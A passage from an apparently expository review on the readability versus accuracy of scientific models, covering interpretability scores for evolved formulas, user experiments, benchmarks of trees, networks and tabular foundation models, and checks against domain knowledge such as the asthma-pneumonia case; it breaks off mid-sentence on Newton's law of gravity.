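For formulas, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, tried to derive a better measure from people's answers. They generated 1,000 random formulas and published an online quiz, which drew 334 responses. Each person answered four questions about a formula's output and four about its behaviour, such as whether it could become negative as one input varied. The questions were meant to capture two of Lipton's senses of interpretability, simulatability and decomposability. The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by people's confidence and fitted a linear model to the result:

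score = 79.1 − 0.2 × symbols − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nestings.

Symbols include inputs, constants and operations. Non-arithmetic operations are those such as sines and square roots, and a nesting is one of these applied directly to the result of another. The equation gives these scores for the Kasumigaura formula and three invented ones:

| Formula | Symbols | Score |
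|---|---|---|
| 4600.42/S + T | 5 | 77.1 |
| a/(b + c/(d + e/f)) | 11 | 74.4 |
| cos(x) + √x · sin(x) | 8 | 64.8 |
| cos(sin(√x)) | 4 | 57.6 |

The shortest formula gets the lowest score. This fits an objection to size measures that de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues (2024) raise in *SRBench++*, a benchmark for symbolic regression. They note that a chain of three functions has only four symbols but can be harder to reason about than an eight-symbol sum like the one in the table.

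The second row shows a weakness of the learned score. The score treats division as ordinary arithmetic, so the nested fraction scores almost as well as the Kasumigaura formula. But to work out what happens when f rises, a reader has to follow the change through three divisions, each of which can reverse its direction. This is why the nested fractions evolved for Lake Kasumigaura were hard to read.

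The score is also imprecise. Virgolin and colleagues fitted it to 73 groups of similar formulas, and in cross-validation it explained about half of the variation, with an average error of 26%. This error is larger than the gap between the top and bottom rows of the table. The score may still be useful inside an evolutionary search, which compares thousands of candidates. On 13 datasets, searches that used the score found formulas at least as accurate as those from searches that minimised length, at the same trade-off between accuracy and readability.

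Both measures ignore what the symbols stand for. The quiz used inputs with names like x1, so nobody could notice a temperature added to a concentration. *Scaling up unbiased search-based symbolic regression* has an example in which meaning matters more than the number of symbols. One formula for a pendulum that gradually comes to rest multiplies an exponential decay by an oscillation, while another adds five cosines. Both predict well outside the training data, but a physicist can recognise friction and swinging only in the first. A count of symbols would also favour the first formula, but only because it is shorter.

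### Do people notice when a clear model is wrong?

Scientists want readable models partly so they can catch mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people do this, in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model had either two inputs or eight, and only some participants could see its coefficients. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

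The two-input model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. People who could see this were better at guessing the model's predictions, as the researchers had expected. But they did not follow those predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box. They would have done better to follow the model more closely, because it was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

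The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model did not account for this odd combination and priced the apartment $700,000 higher than one of the same size with a single bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's coefficients corrected this excessive price less than people who could not.

One possible explanation is that people who understood the model anchored on their own guess of its prediction, which they had just written down and which was too high. Another is that the coefficients distracted them from the apartment itself. The fourth experiment left out the guess, and people who saw the coefficients still corrected the price less, so anchoring on their own guess cannot be the whole explanation. Adding a warning that the apartment was unusual removed the difference, which supports the distraction explanation.

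In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they learned anything about the model, and seeing the coefficients no longer made them worse at correcting mistakes. Scientists could take the same precaution. For example, an ecologist could write down which inputs should matter, and in which direction, before looking at the fitted tree.

Transparency can still help people find a model's errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing from the coefficients that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, which they say would have been harder with an opaque model. Reading the model helped the researchers find its faults, although it hindered participants who were pricing one apartment after another. A scientist who examines a model before publishing it is more like the researchers, while a lake manager who checks its forecast every morning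 is more like the participants. The experiments used only one linear model, so they do not show whether a tree or an evolved formula would distract people in the same way.

Researchers working on two real policy problems in 2022 also found that people did not reliably understand readable models better than opaque ones. They tested whether people could anticipate a model's output and name its most important input, and asked how well people felt they understood it. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and suggested that supposedly readable models have their own weaknesses and that extra information can confuse people, as the coefficients did in the apartment experiments.

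These are fairly modest tests of understanding, however. Someone could correctly name Secchi depth as the most important input in the Kasumigaura formula without realising that it is partly an effect of the algae. People who answer such questions equally well for two models may not be able to find the faults in both.

### Can a tree and a formula be ranked?

The philosopher Tim Räz (2024) argues in *ML interpretability* that even simple models do not share a single scale of interpretability, although the conventional ranking puts trees above evolved formulas. He examines only how a person comes to understand the function a model computes, not whether the model is true of the world.

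Räz finds that people understand linear models and decision trees in different ways. In a linear model, one more millimetre of rain has the same effect everywhere, so a reader who knows how the model behaves at one site knows how it behaves at all of them. In a tree, a reader cannot infer the prediction in one leaf from the prediction in another, so they have to start with how the tree divides the whole dataset and work down to the values in the leaves.

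He identifies four things that make a model harder to understand: more inputs, a larger model, more complicated curves for single inputs, and more complicated interactions between inputs. These do not always occur together. An additive model can have a very wavy curve for each input but no interactions. A small tree can have an interaction between four inputs and still be easy to follow, because the interaction is a series of yes-or-no questions. Anyone combining the four into one score would have to decide how much waviness is as bad as a given amount of interaction.

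Multivariate adaptive regression splines, a method that combines features of linear models and trees, require such a decision. The method adds and multiplies bent lines of the form max(0, x − t), then removes terms to keep the model simple. Its penalty for complexity depends on the number of terms and the number of bends. Räz points out that no theory determines how much weight each should get, so the researcher has to choose on practical grounds.

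Räz's argument also applies to evolved formulas, though he doesn't discuss them. For example, a reader may ask what happens to the insect's mismatch when both dates move a week later. The formula, |x1 − x2|, shows at once that the mismatch is unchanged, while the 85-leaf tree would require comparing many pairs of leaves. For the seed that needs warm, wet soil, such questions are easier to answer with the tree.

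Experiments provide a common scale for one task at a time, since researchers can time people and count their mistakes on any model. But the ranking may change with the task, and someone still has to decide which tasks matter. The ranking of trees above evolved formulas therefore has no clear meaning until its defenders say what the reader is supposed to do with the model.

### Specialists reading models of their own field

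The readers in the experiments on tables, trees, random formulas and apartments were mostly students, computing specialists and members of the public. SRBench++ instead had a specialist judge models of her own subject. According to *ERBench* (2026), a later benchmark, SRBench++ introduced expert ratings of interpretability to tests of symbolic regression.

The task was to predict Covid-19 cases, hospitalisations and deaths in New York state two weeks ahead. M. S. Majumder, an infectious-disease expert, saw each program's best formula, its accuracy, a simplicity score and plots of its predictions. She rated the statement "I trust this model" from 1 to 5. The final score combined her rating with accuracy and simplicity. *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2023), the first report on the contest, gave scores ranging from 5.75 for the winner,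 uDSR, to 2.72 for the lowest of eight programs. uDSR had produced a plausible linear model with one interaction.

Having an expert rate the formulas improves on counting symbols, but it is weak evidence that people understand them. The only expert also co-wrote the paper. She could see the accuracy and simplicity scores, so her ratings may partly reflect them. She could also have trusted a formula because its plots looked good, without following the algebra. De Franca and colleagues acknowledge that even an expert first has to decide what counts as interpretable, and that other researchers cannot easily reproduce such ratings for new programs.

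Specialists may well do better than students, since they know which relations are plausible. But that knowledge also makes it easier to find an explanation for whatever the model contains. Talib and colleagues, who knew the two Dutch lakes well, may have done this when they read competition for light into their evolved rules. None of these experiments measured how often that happens. Researchers could measure it by showing ecologists a mix of trees, some fitted to real field data and some to the same data with the outcomes shuffled, and counting how many of the meaningless trees the ecologists explain.

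## Does a readable model predict less well?

A scientist who values a readable model may still prefer an opaque one that predicts much better. Breiman argued in 2001 that scientists would usually face this choice. He compared single decision trees, grown with CART, with random forests on ten datasets, and the forests made fewer mistakes on all ten. These are the shares of new cases that the two methods misclassified on five of them:

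| Data | Single tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Types of glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Satellite images | 14.8% | 8.6% |
| Letters of the alphabet | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |

Breiman gave single trees a B for prediction and forests an A+. For interpretability he gave forests an F, because nobody could disentangle the votes of 100 trees. "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods," he concluded, and he advised researchers to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand why the model works.

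Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a person's age. On such data, she writes, deep networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules, provided the researcher has prepared the data well. One of her examples is COMPAS, the commercial program behind the rearrest dataset described earlier, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about a person. Rudin reports that three rules predict rearrest equally well. The rules predict rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three.

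Rudin also helped to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records dating back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. But the team could read its simpler models and discuss them with power engineers, who helped find faults in the data. Fixing those faults improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm had. In this case readability made the final model more accurate, a benefit that a benchmark on fixed data cannot measure.

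The two positions are logically compatible, since a conflict between readability and accuracy can be usual without being necessary, but Breiman and Rudin disagree about how often it occurs. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores, told Breiman that his readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, says such results are the norm for tabular data with noisy outcomes. She thinks Breiman saw a conflict because he judged simple models by linear regression and CART, although additive models and optimised trees predict better and still fit on a sheet of paper.

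### Networks, evolved programs and model trees in hydrology

Elshorbagy, Corzo and colleagues (2010), in *Experimental investigation of the predictive capabilities of data driven modeling techniques*, tested neural networks, genetic programming and M5 model trees on the same data in five prediction tasks. One task was to predict evapotranspiration, the water that soil and plants return to the air, at a reclaimed mine site in Alberta. Two were to predict soil moisture, one in an upper layer of peat and the other in a lower layer of glacial till. The last two were to predict the daily flow of the Ourthe, a river in the Meuse basin, one from five days of rainfall alone and the other using the previous day's flow as well.

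For each task, the researchers split the records at random in 12 different ways. Half of the records went to training, a sixth to deciding when to stop training, and a third to testing. The index below combines four measures of error, and lower is better. The figures are averages over the 12 splits. Ordinary linear regression and an evolutionary search that builds polynomials with at most five terms serve as comparisons.

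| Task | Neural network | Genetic programming | M5 model tree | Evolved polynomial | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evapotranspiration | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Peat moisture | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Till moisture | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Runoff from rain alone | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Runoff with previous day's flow | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.48 |

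The networks did not beat genetic programming or the model trees on any task. On evapotranspiration they did worse than even linear regression. When the previous day's flow was available, a forecast that repeated it scored 0.35 on the index, better than the networks' 0.47. The index slightly understates the networks' performance here, because their root mean square error was a little lower than that of repeating yesterday's flow (9.1 against 10.1 cubic metres per second). The model trees' error was much lower, at 5.2.

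Elshorbagy and colleagues conclude that the networks imposed more complexity than nearly linear data required. This can't fully explain the results, since a network can approximate a straight line well, and poor training probably contributed. On one split of the evapotranspiration data, the network's predictions had an average bias of 58 watts per square metre, when the average value was about 144. When the inputs for predicting runoff included the previous day's flow, the networks' error rose by 127% between training and testing, compared with 15% for the model trees and 11% for genetic programming. The networks were also small, averaging seven hidden units in a single layer. The results are fair evidence about the networks a hydrologist could easily train in 2010.

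The results for soil moisture were different. The values varied so little that Elshorbagy and colleagues relied mainly on the correlation between predictions and observations. For till, the correlation was 0.57 for genetic programming and 0.55 for the networks, but 0.46 for the model trees and 0.44 for the evolved polynomials. They attribute this result to water storage in the soil, which makes the response to the weather strongly non-linear.

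The paper does not show that the winning genetic programs were readable, so their success can't be counted as a success for readable models. The researchers used Discipulus, commercial software that evolves lists of machine instructions, and allowed comparisons, conditions and trigonometric functions. They printed none of the evolved programs and didn't report how many leaves the model trees had. The five-term polynomials are a better test because their form keeps them short. They were almost as accurate as genetic programming on evapotranspiration and runoff, but clearly less accurate on soil moisture.

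Networks have since become much better at predicting runoff. A river's response to rain depends on water that has built up over months in snow and soil, but Elshorbagy's networks received only five days of rainfall. A long short-term memory network is a recurrent network that processes the weather day by day and learns what to store and what to discard. In 2019, Kratzert and colleagues trained such networks on about 30 years of daily data from 531 river basins in the United States and tested them on basins left out of the training. They measured accuracy with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for a model no better than the river's average flow. The networks had a median of 0.69, compared with 0.64 for a conventional model of water in the soil, even though hydrologists had calibrated that model separately for each basin.

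That comparison did not include evolved formulas or model trees, so it does not directly measure how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. Still, it means the 2010 results are not good evidence that networks are bad at predicting rivers. The newer networks were also trained on hundreds of rivers together, while Elshorbagy and colleagues fitted each network to about 2,000 days of data from one river.

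### Readable models on hundreds of datasets

The benchmark by Billa and colleagues covers far more data, with 137 regression datasets and 79 classification datasets. But it cannot show whether readable models predict less well than opaque ones, because the researchers consider all sixteen methods interpretable. They included no random forest, boosted ensemble or ordinary neural network as a baseline, so when they call modern interpretable methods competitive, they can only mean competitive with one another.

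Among the readable models in the benchmark, the explainable boosting machine was the most accurate for regression. It is an additive model that fits a curve to each input using many small boosted trees, and it can include interactions between some pairs of inputs. Symbolic regression with PySR came second, though its scores were not significantly different. Single decision trees did considerably worse, and linear models did worst. So if an ecologist finds that a decision tree predicts much less accurately than an opaque network, much of the gap may come from choosing a decision tree rather than from requiring a readable model.

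For classification, the explainable boosting machine had a slight advantage, but the results of most other methods overlapped too much to give a stable ranking. Billa and colleagues could predict from a dataset's characteristics which method would perform best for regression, but not for classification, where they advise researchers to try several methods.

These results support only half of Rudin's reply to Breiman. Additive models clearly improve on the linear models Breiman had in mind. Optimised trees, however, were about as accurate as greedy ones in this benchmark, with the greedy trees slightly ahead. Optimisation made the trees smaller, which is valuable in itself, but did not improve on the grade of B that Breiman gave trees for prediction.

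Billa and colleagues also tested regression models on outcomes outside their training range, by withholding a quarter of the outcome range at a time. Decision trees fell in the ranking. Each leaf predicts an average of training outcomes, so a tree trained on data without large floods can't predict one, however much rain falls. A formula can predict outcomes beyond its training range, though those predictions may be wrong.

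*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compares seven kinds of interpretable additive model with seven common machine learning models on twenty tabular datasets. From 68,500 model runs, it concludes that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. This result refutes the idea that only opaque models can be accurate, but interpretable models may still be less accurate on some datasets.

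A systematic review, *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), also found no significant difference in performance between additive models and neural networks in recent years, although many studies had left out information that the reviewers needed. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) credits the statistician David Hand with the older finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. The remaining gap may be important in a flood warning, even if it is negligible in a survey of plant habitats.

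Symbolic regression has its own benchmark, SRBench. In the original 2021 version, an evolutionary program called Operon predicted real data more accurately than boosted trees and random forests. Its formulas were much smaller than a boosted ensemble but often ran to dozens of symbols, so a scientist might not be able to read them. In a 2025 update, which also measured formula size and energy use, no single program was best on all datasets.

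### Boosted trees and pretrained networks

Most of these comparisons were made when boosted trees were usually the most accurate choice for tabular data. Pretrained networks, which are also opaque, have since overtaken them on the main benchmarks. The best-known are the TabPFN series, which are trained in advance on many artificial tables. A researcher gives the network the training records and the new cases, and it returns predictions without adjusting its weights.

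TabArena, a public benchmark with 51 datasets, ranks methods by Elo rating, the system used for chess players. If one method's rating is d points above another's, the expected share of datasets on which it wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

*Thinking in Depth* (2026) reports that LightGBM, a leading program for boosted trees, had a rating of 1,483 after tuning. The pretrained networks TabPFN-3 and TabFM had ratings of 1,729 and 1,883, so they should beat LightGBM about 80% and 91% of the time, respectively. RealMLP, a network trained from scratch on each dataset, had a rating of 1,558, so even without pretraining, a carefully tuned network now has a slight advantage over boosted trees.

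The leading models change every few months. In May 2026, the technical report *TabPFN-3* (2026) ranked that model and its slower variants above all others. By November, according to *TabAbax* (2026), Kumo-Tabular ranked first of 99 methods with a rating of 1,957, ahead of TabPFN-3.5 at 1,859. TabArena also reports how much the best method for each dataset would reduce a given method's error. For TabPFN-3, this figure rose from 6.9% in May to 11.0% in September, as reported in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), and 11.7% in November, because better rivals kept appearing.

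Readable models did not do especially well on TabArena even before these networks arrived. When the benchmark started in 2025, linear models were near the bottom, and the explainable boosting machine was above random forests but below the leading boosted-tree programs. *Tabular Models Benchmark* (Kalelioğlu, 2026), a commercial analyst's comparison on 19 datasets, rated logistic regression at 554, slightly above the boosted-tree program XGBoost at 527. This supports Rudin's claim about conventional opaque models. But it rated TabPFN-3.5 at 1,363, a lead over logistic regression that corresponds to winning about 99 times out of 100.

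These ratings record how often a method wins, and a method can win almost every time by a trivial margin. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares two opaque models, TabPFN-3 and XGBoost, on eight medical datasets. On a scale where 1 is perfect, TabPFN-3 scored 0.842 on diabetes and 0.901 on heart disease, while XGBoost scored 0.828 and 0.885. XGBoost was ahead on two databases of intensive-care records, by 0.819 to 0.792 on one and 0.792 to 0.759 on the other. The two models' scores differed by at most 0.033 on any of the eight datasets. A doctor choosing between either of these models and a readable additive model would need to know the additive model's score on the same patients, rather than its rank.

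Two other cautions apply to TabArena. The blogger mindfulmodeler (2026) points out in *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)* that researchers from the lab that published TabPFN help run the benchmark, but does not suspect any wrongdoing. TabArena's datasets have between 500 and 100,000 training records, so an ecologist with 200 sites would have to repeat the comparison.

Pretrained networks such as TabPFN are opaque in an additional way, because they produce no separate model of the problem for a scientist to inspect. An ordinary network trained on an orchid survey has weights fitted to that survey. TabPFN uses the same weights for the orchid survey as for a set of credit records, and everything specific to the orchids comes from the training table, which the network processes for each prediction.

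### Images, sequences and weather fields

Rudin's claim depends on inputs that already mean something. In an image, the inputs are the brightness values of individual pixels, which mean little on their own. Each of Breiman's handwritten digits was a 16-by-16 grid of pixels, or 256 inputs. A neural network designed for the task misclassified 5.1% of the digits, compared with 6.2% for the forest and 17.1% for the single tree.

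Here the single tree is inaccurate and also loses almost all of its readability, which is its main advantage. Its questions would be of the form "is pixel 137 darker than 0.4?", and a reader can't dispute that threshold as a botanist can dispute a temperature threshold. If the digit shifts one pixel to the right, the same question applies to a different part of the stroke.

Before networks dominated image recognition, researchers designed features by hand, such as the directions of edges in each part of the picture. In a 2012 contest to recognise 1,000 kinds of object in photographs, the correct answer was missing from the network AlexNet's five best guesses 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the best entry that relied on hand-designed features. That entry was not readable either, because it combined many thousands of such features.

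In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) define the trade-off as the claim that improving performance necessarily reduces explainability for some real tasks, not all. Rudin doubts that neural networks find patterns that a well-designed simple model could not also use. Their main objection is that researchers tried for decades to write down the right features for images and language and failed, although nearly everyone can recognise a face or understand a sentence. Crook and colleagues infer that some patterns are too complex for simple models.

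The inference is plausible but not conclusive, because there may be simple features that have not been found. But the earlier neuron counts for language models support Crook and colleagues, since a model built from those neurons would be far too large to follow even if each neuron had a plain meaning.

Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision. She argues that researchers can build some interpretability into vision networks without losing accuracy. Such a network may be easier to check, but it isn't readable in the way a small decision tree is.

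Whether a readable model works for biological sequences depends on the question. The letter at one position in a genome means little by itself, and a decision tree that split on positions would fail as soon as an insertion shifted the sequence. But biologists can write some motifs, such as the Nudix box, as a short, readable pattern of required and optional amino acids. This works because they already know what to look for, so it does not help with a binding site that nobody has described.

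Weather forecasting has the clearest current numbers. GraphCast, a neural network that Google DeepMind published in 2023, starts from 227 values, such as temperature and wind at various heights, at each of about a million points around the globe. It predicts these values six hours ahead and repeats the step to forecast up to ten days. It was more accurate than the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time. The Centre began running its own neural network, AIFS, as an operational forecast in February 2025, and reported gains of up to 20% over its physics-based models on many measures.

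The nearest thing to a readable rival in weather forecasting is the physics-based model, rather than a decision tree or an evolved formula. Its core equations describe how air moves and how it gains and loses heat. A meteorologist can explain every term, so the model is decomposable in Lipton's sense. It is not simulatable, because nobody could work through millions of grid cells by hand, and it also contains rough approximations for processes such as cloud formation. The theory behind it took physicists and meteorologists more than a century to develop. The neural networks depend on that theory too, because they learn from reconstructions of past weather that combine observations with a physics-based model.

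Each input in a weather field, unlike a pixel, has a plain meaning, such as the temperature over Lisbon. But a short formula can't forecast the weather well, because a forecast for Paris depends a little on a vast number of these values, in a combination that changes from day to day.

### Noise, sample size and the form of the relation

Noise can hide a large difference between models. Take the short evolved formula for the insect, (x1 − x2)² + 0.17, which has a root mean square error of 0.075 against the true harm. Suppose an opaque model reproduces the true harm exactly, and an ecologist tests both on field measurements. If the measurements have a standard error of 0.05, the opaque model's error is 0.05 and the formula's is

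√(0.05² + 0.075²) = 0.09,

which is 80% higher. If the measurements have a standard error of 0.3, the two errors are 0.30 and 0.31, a difference of 3%.

Rudin makes a stronger argument about noise. When outcomes vary at random even among cases with identical inputs, flexible models tend to overfit, so researchers have to restrict themselves to simpler ones. Noise also enlarges the Rashomon set, the set of nearly equally good models. If that set is large and simple models can approximate complex ones, it probably contains a simple model. Both conditions matter, because a large set of good neural networks doesn't guarantee a good decision tree if trees approximate the relation poorly.

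Breiman's own figures fit this argument. On the diabetes dataset, where two people with the same test results may differ in whether they have the disease, the single tree did almost as well as the forest. A letter can nearly always be identified from its image, and on the letters dataset the tree made more than three times as many mistakes as the forest. That dataset also had about twenty times as many records, so noise may not be the only reason for the difference.

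Rudin goes too far in saying that complex networks can't make progress on noisy problems. Pretrained networks now win most comparisons on TabArena, whose real-world tables usually contain noise. Still, the small margins on the medical data are what we would expect from her argument. Low noise doesn't always favour opaque models either. A planet's motion is almost free of noise, and a short formula describes it better than any decision forest because the relation is simple.

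Sample size matters because a flexible model has more to learn. When a researcher fits p adjustable constants to n records by least squares, the expected squared error on new cases rises by roughly

σ² p / n,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose the ecologist compares the insect formula, with its one constant, with a network of five hidden units, which has 21 parameters. The formula has a permanent squared error of 0.075², or about 0.0056, because its shape is wrong. With noise of 0.3, the network's 20 extra parameters add 0.09 × 20 / n. The two are equal at about 320 records. With fewer records the formula predicts better, and with more the network does. Doubling the noise makes the break-even point four times as high. The calculation is rough for a real network, and it takes the formula's shape as given, although the search for that shape also uses up data.

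Symbolic regression followed this pattern in Billa and colleagues' study. It did exceptionally well on small datasets but ranked lower against other methods as the number of records grew. Longer running times did not help. The formulas stayed very short however much data was available, and the researchers suspect that the rule for choosing the final formula penalised length too heavily. A scientist with a large dataset can therefore look further down PySR's list of formulas and check whether a longer one predicts noticeably better. A pretrained network such as TabPFN depends less on the number of new records, because its weights were learned from other tables.

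The form of the relation can matter more than noise or sample size. An additive model with one curve per input would predict the harm to the insect poorly. Averaged over all possible leafing dates of the food plant, an insect that hatches in the middle of the season suffers a harm of 0.25, and one that hatches at either end suffers 0.5. The curves can represent this tendency but not the mismatch between the two dates. Even the best pair of curves accounts for only 20% of the variation in harm, and more data would not improve it. If the ecologist adds a joint surface for the two dates, the model can approximate the harm as closely as needed, and a coloured map of that surface would show low harm along the diagonal, where the two dates match.

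Such repairs are harder when an interaction involves more inputs. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy on datasets dominated by high-order interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on several others at once. A reader can inspect a map of two inputs, but not a surface in five dimensions. An ecologist can test for such interactions by fitting an additive model with pairwise terms and a boosted ensemble to the same training data. If the ensemble predicts clearly better on held-out sites, the additive model is probably missing an interaction between three or more inputs, and adding a new input, such as the difference between two dates, may capture it.

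## Why is an opaque model harder to check against domain knowledge?

A model can score well on held-out data and still contradict what a field knows about its subject. To find such contradictions, scientists check whether each input moves the prediction in the right direction, whether the units agree, whether the model treats an effect as a cause, and whether it behaves sensibly in extreme cases and beyond the range of the data. They can make most of these checks on a readable model by looking at its parts, but they have to run an opaque model on chosen inputs, so they find only the faults that someone thought to test for.

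### Checking a river model

The invented model tree from earlier forecasts a river's flow as 0.9 times today's flow after a week with less than 20 mm of rain. Otherwise, it forecasts 0.7 times today's flow plus 0.3 times the rainfall.

Each equation looks sensible alone, but a hydrologist who compares them at the threshold will find a mistake. If today's flow is 100 cubic metres per second, the forecast is 90 with just under 20 mm of rain but 70 + 6 = 76 with exactly 20 mm, so more rain lowers the predicted flow. Simple algebra shows that this happens whenever today's flow is above 30. If a neural network made the same predictions, someone could find the fault only by varying the rainfall around 20 mm with today's flow above 30. At a flow of 20, the same test would show the forecast rising from 18 to 20, as it should.

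Without rain, the tree's equation multiplies the flow by 0.9 every day, which leaves about 4% of it after a month. A hydrologist who knows that groundwater feeds this river through dry summers can reject the equation just by reading it. To check a network for the same flaw, somebody has to simulate a month without rain, using each day's forecast as the next day's input.

Predictions far outside the data can be absurd. In the small plant network described earlier, the prediction at a site of medium temperature (T = 0.5) is 3.5 − R once rainfall R is above 0.5. At R = 4, four times the top of the rainfall scale, the network predicts −0.5 plants. A network with thousands of such units also follows a straight line far enough from its data, but nobody can tell what it will predict there without running it.

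A reader can easily check the units in a formula and see, for example, that the Lake Kasumigaura formula adds a temperature to a concentration. A large network has no terms with recognisable units, so a physicist has to devise a test. For example, the period of a pendulum's small swings depends on its length divided by the strength of gravity, so doubling both should leave the prediction unchanged. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (2026) finds that pretrained networks for tabular data interpolate physical data well but show no sign of using the structure that units impose. The random artificial systems used for pretraining have no such structure.

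Researchers can also test an opaque model against a known law. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) trained a network on simulated orbits without giving it any physical laws, then compared frequencies in the network's internal activity with the sizes of the orbits. Under Kepler's third law, frequency is proportional to orbit size raised to the power −1.5, and the fitted power was −1.4991. To run this test, the researchers had to know which law to look for.

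A readable formula still needs checking. According to the review *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026), researchers must test any formula from symbolic regression on held-out regimes and against dimensional and limiting-case constraints. Being able to read the formula only makes some of those tests quicker.

### Species ranges predicted from paintings

Test scores cannot replace checks against domain knowledge, because a model can score well even when its inputs are meaningless. In *Paintings predict the distribution of species*, Fourcade and colleagues (2018) modelled the ranges of 509 European species, once with real data on climate and terrain and once with false environmental data made from paintings. Most of the models based on paintings counted as good by the usual measures, and some scored better than the models based on real data.

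A likely reason is that both species and paint colours occur in patches. If a painting laid over a map of Europe happens to be brown where the Alps are, brown will predict an alpine plant, even at held-out sites, if those are scattered among the training sites. The scores separated the false models from the real ones better when the researchers tested the models on other areas. They recommend choosing inputs based on the species' known ecology and testing models only on distant areas, and advise caution even then.

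An ecologist would reject a decision tree that split on whether a painting's brownness exceeded 0.6. But readability gives much less protection when an irrelevant input sounds scientifically reasonable. Fourcade and colleagues complain that ecologists often use the same standard set of climate layers for every species. Some of those layers may be as irrelevant to a given plant as the painting, yet almost anyone would find a split on rainfall in the driest month plausible.

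### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a network ranked a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

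Another method in the project learned readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true of the patients in the data because asthma patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than the general population.

Invented figures can show why the rule was dangerous. Suppose 20% of asthma patients would die if sent home, 5% die in intensive care, and 11% of other patients die. If every asthma patient in the records went to intensive care, a model that learns the 5% figure will also be correct for the held-out patients. But if a hospital relies on that figure to send asthma patients home, 20% of them will die.

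The researchers assumed that the network had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew several ways to fix this, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they could not tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for instance, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression for use on patients. The logistic regression model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

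Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model, with interactions between ten pairs of inputs, to one of the project's datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. The model ranked patients correctly 85.8% of the time, compared with 84.6% for a random forest and 84.3% for logistic regression. It beat logistic regression by 1.5 percentage points, close to the original network's margin of about two points on the same data.

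The curves showed the asthma pattern again, and also that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, since such patients may get care earlier and more aggressively. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers believe that the network from the 1990s had also learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody knew at the time because the rule learner, though readable, had not found those patterns and so revealed only some of the network's faults.

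The heart-rate curve revealed a problem in the data. Risk was high for very slow and very fast hearts and did not vary between 40 and 120 beats per minute. The researchers investigated and found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. For 91% of patients the value was zero, apparently because whoever compiled the data had entered normal or unmeasured rates as zero. A neural network could have learned to handle the zeros without anyone noticing them.

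Whether the asthma effect is an error depends on who uses the model. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the unrepaired model good for health insurers but unsafe for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, and asthma patients do well under it. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know the risk without that care. Held-out data record outcomes under the usual care, so a version repaired for doctors may score slightly worse on them.

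### Planets and the law of gravity

Orbits are a cleaner test case than hospital records because physicists know the law behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the next positions of the planets and their sun from earlier positions recorded at regular intervals. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

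Kepler could also predict orbits accurately, by treating them as ellipses. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

F = G · m1 · m2 / r²,

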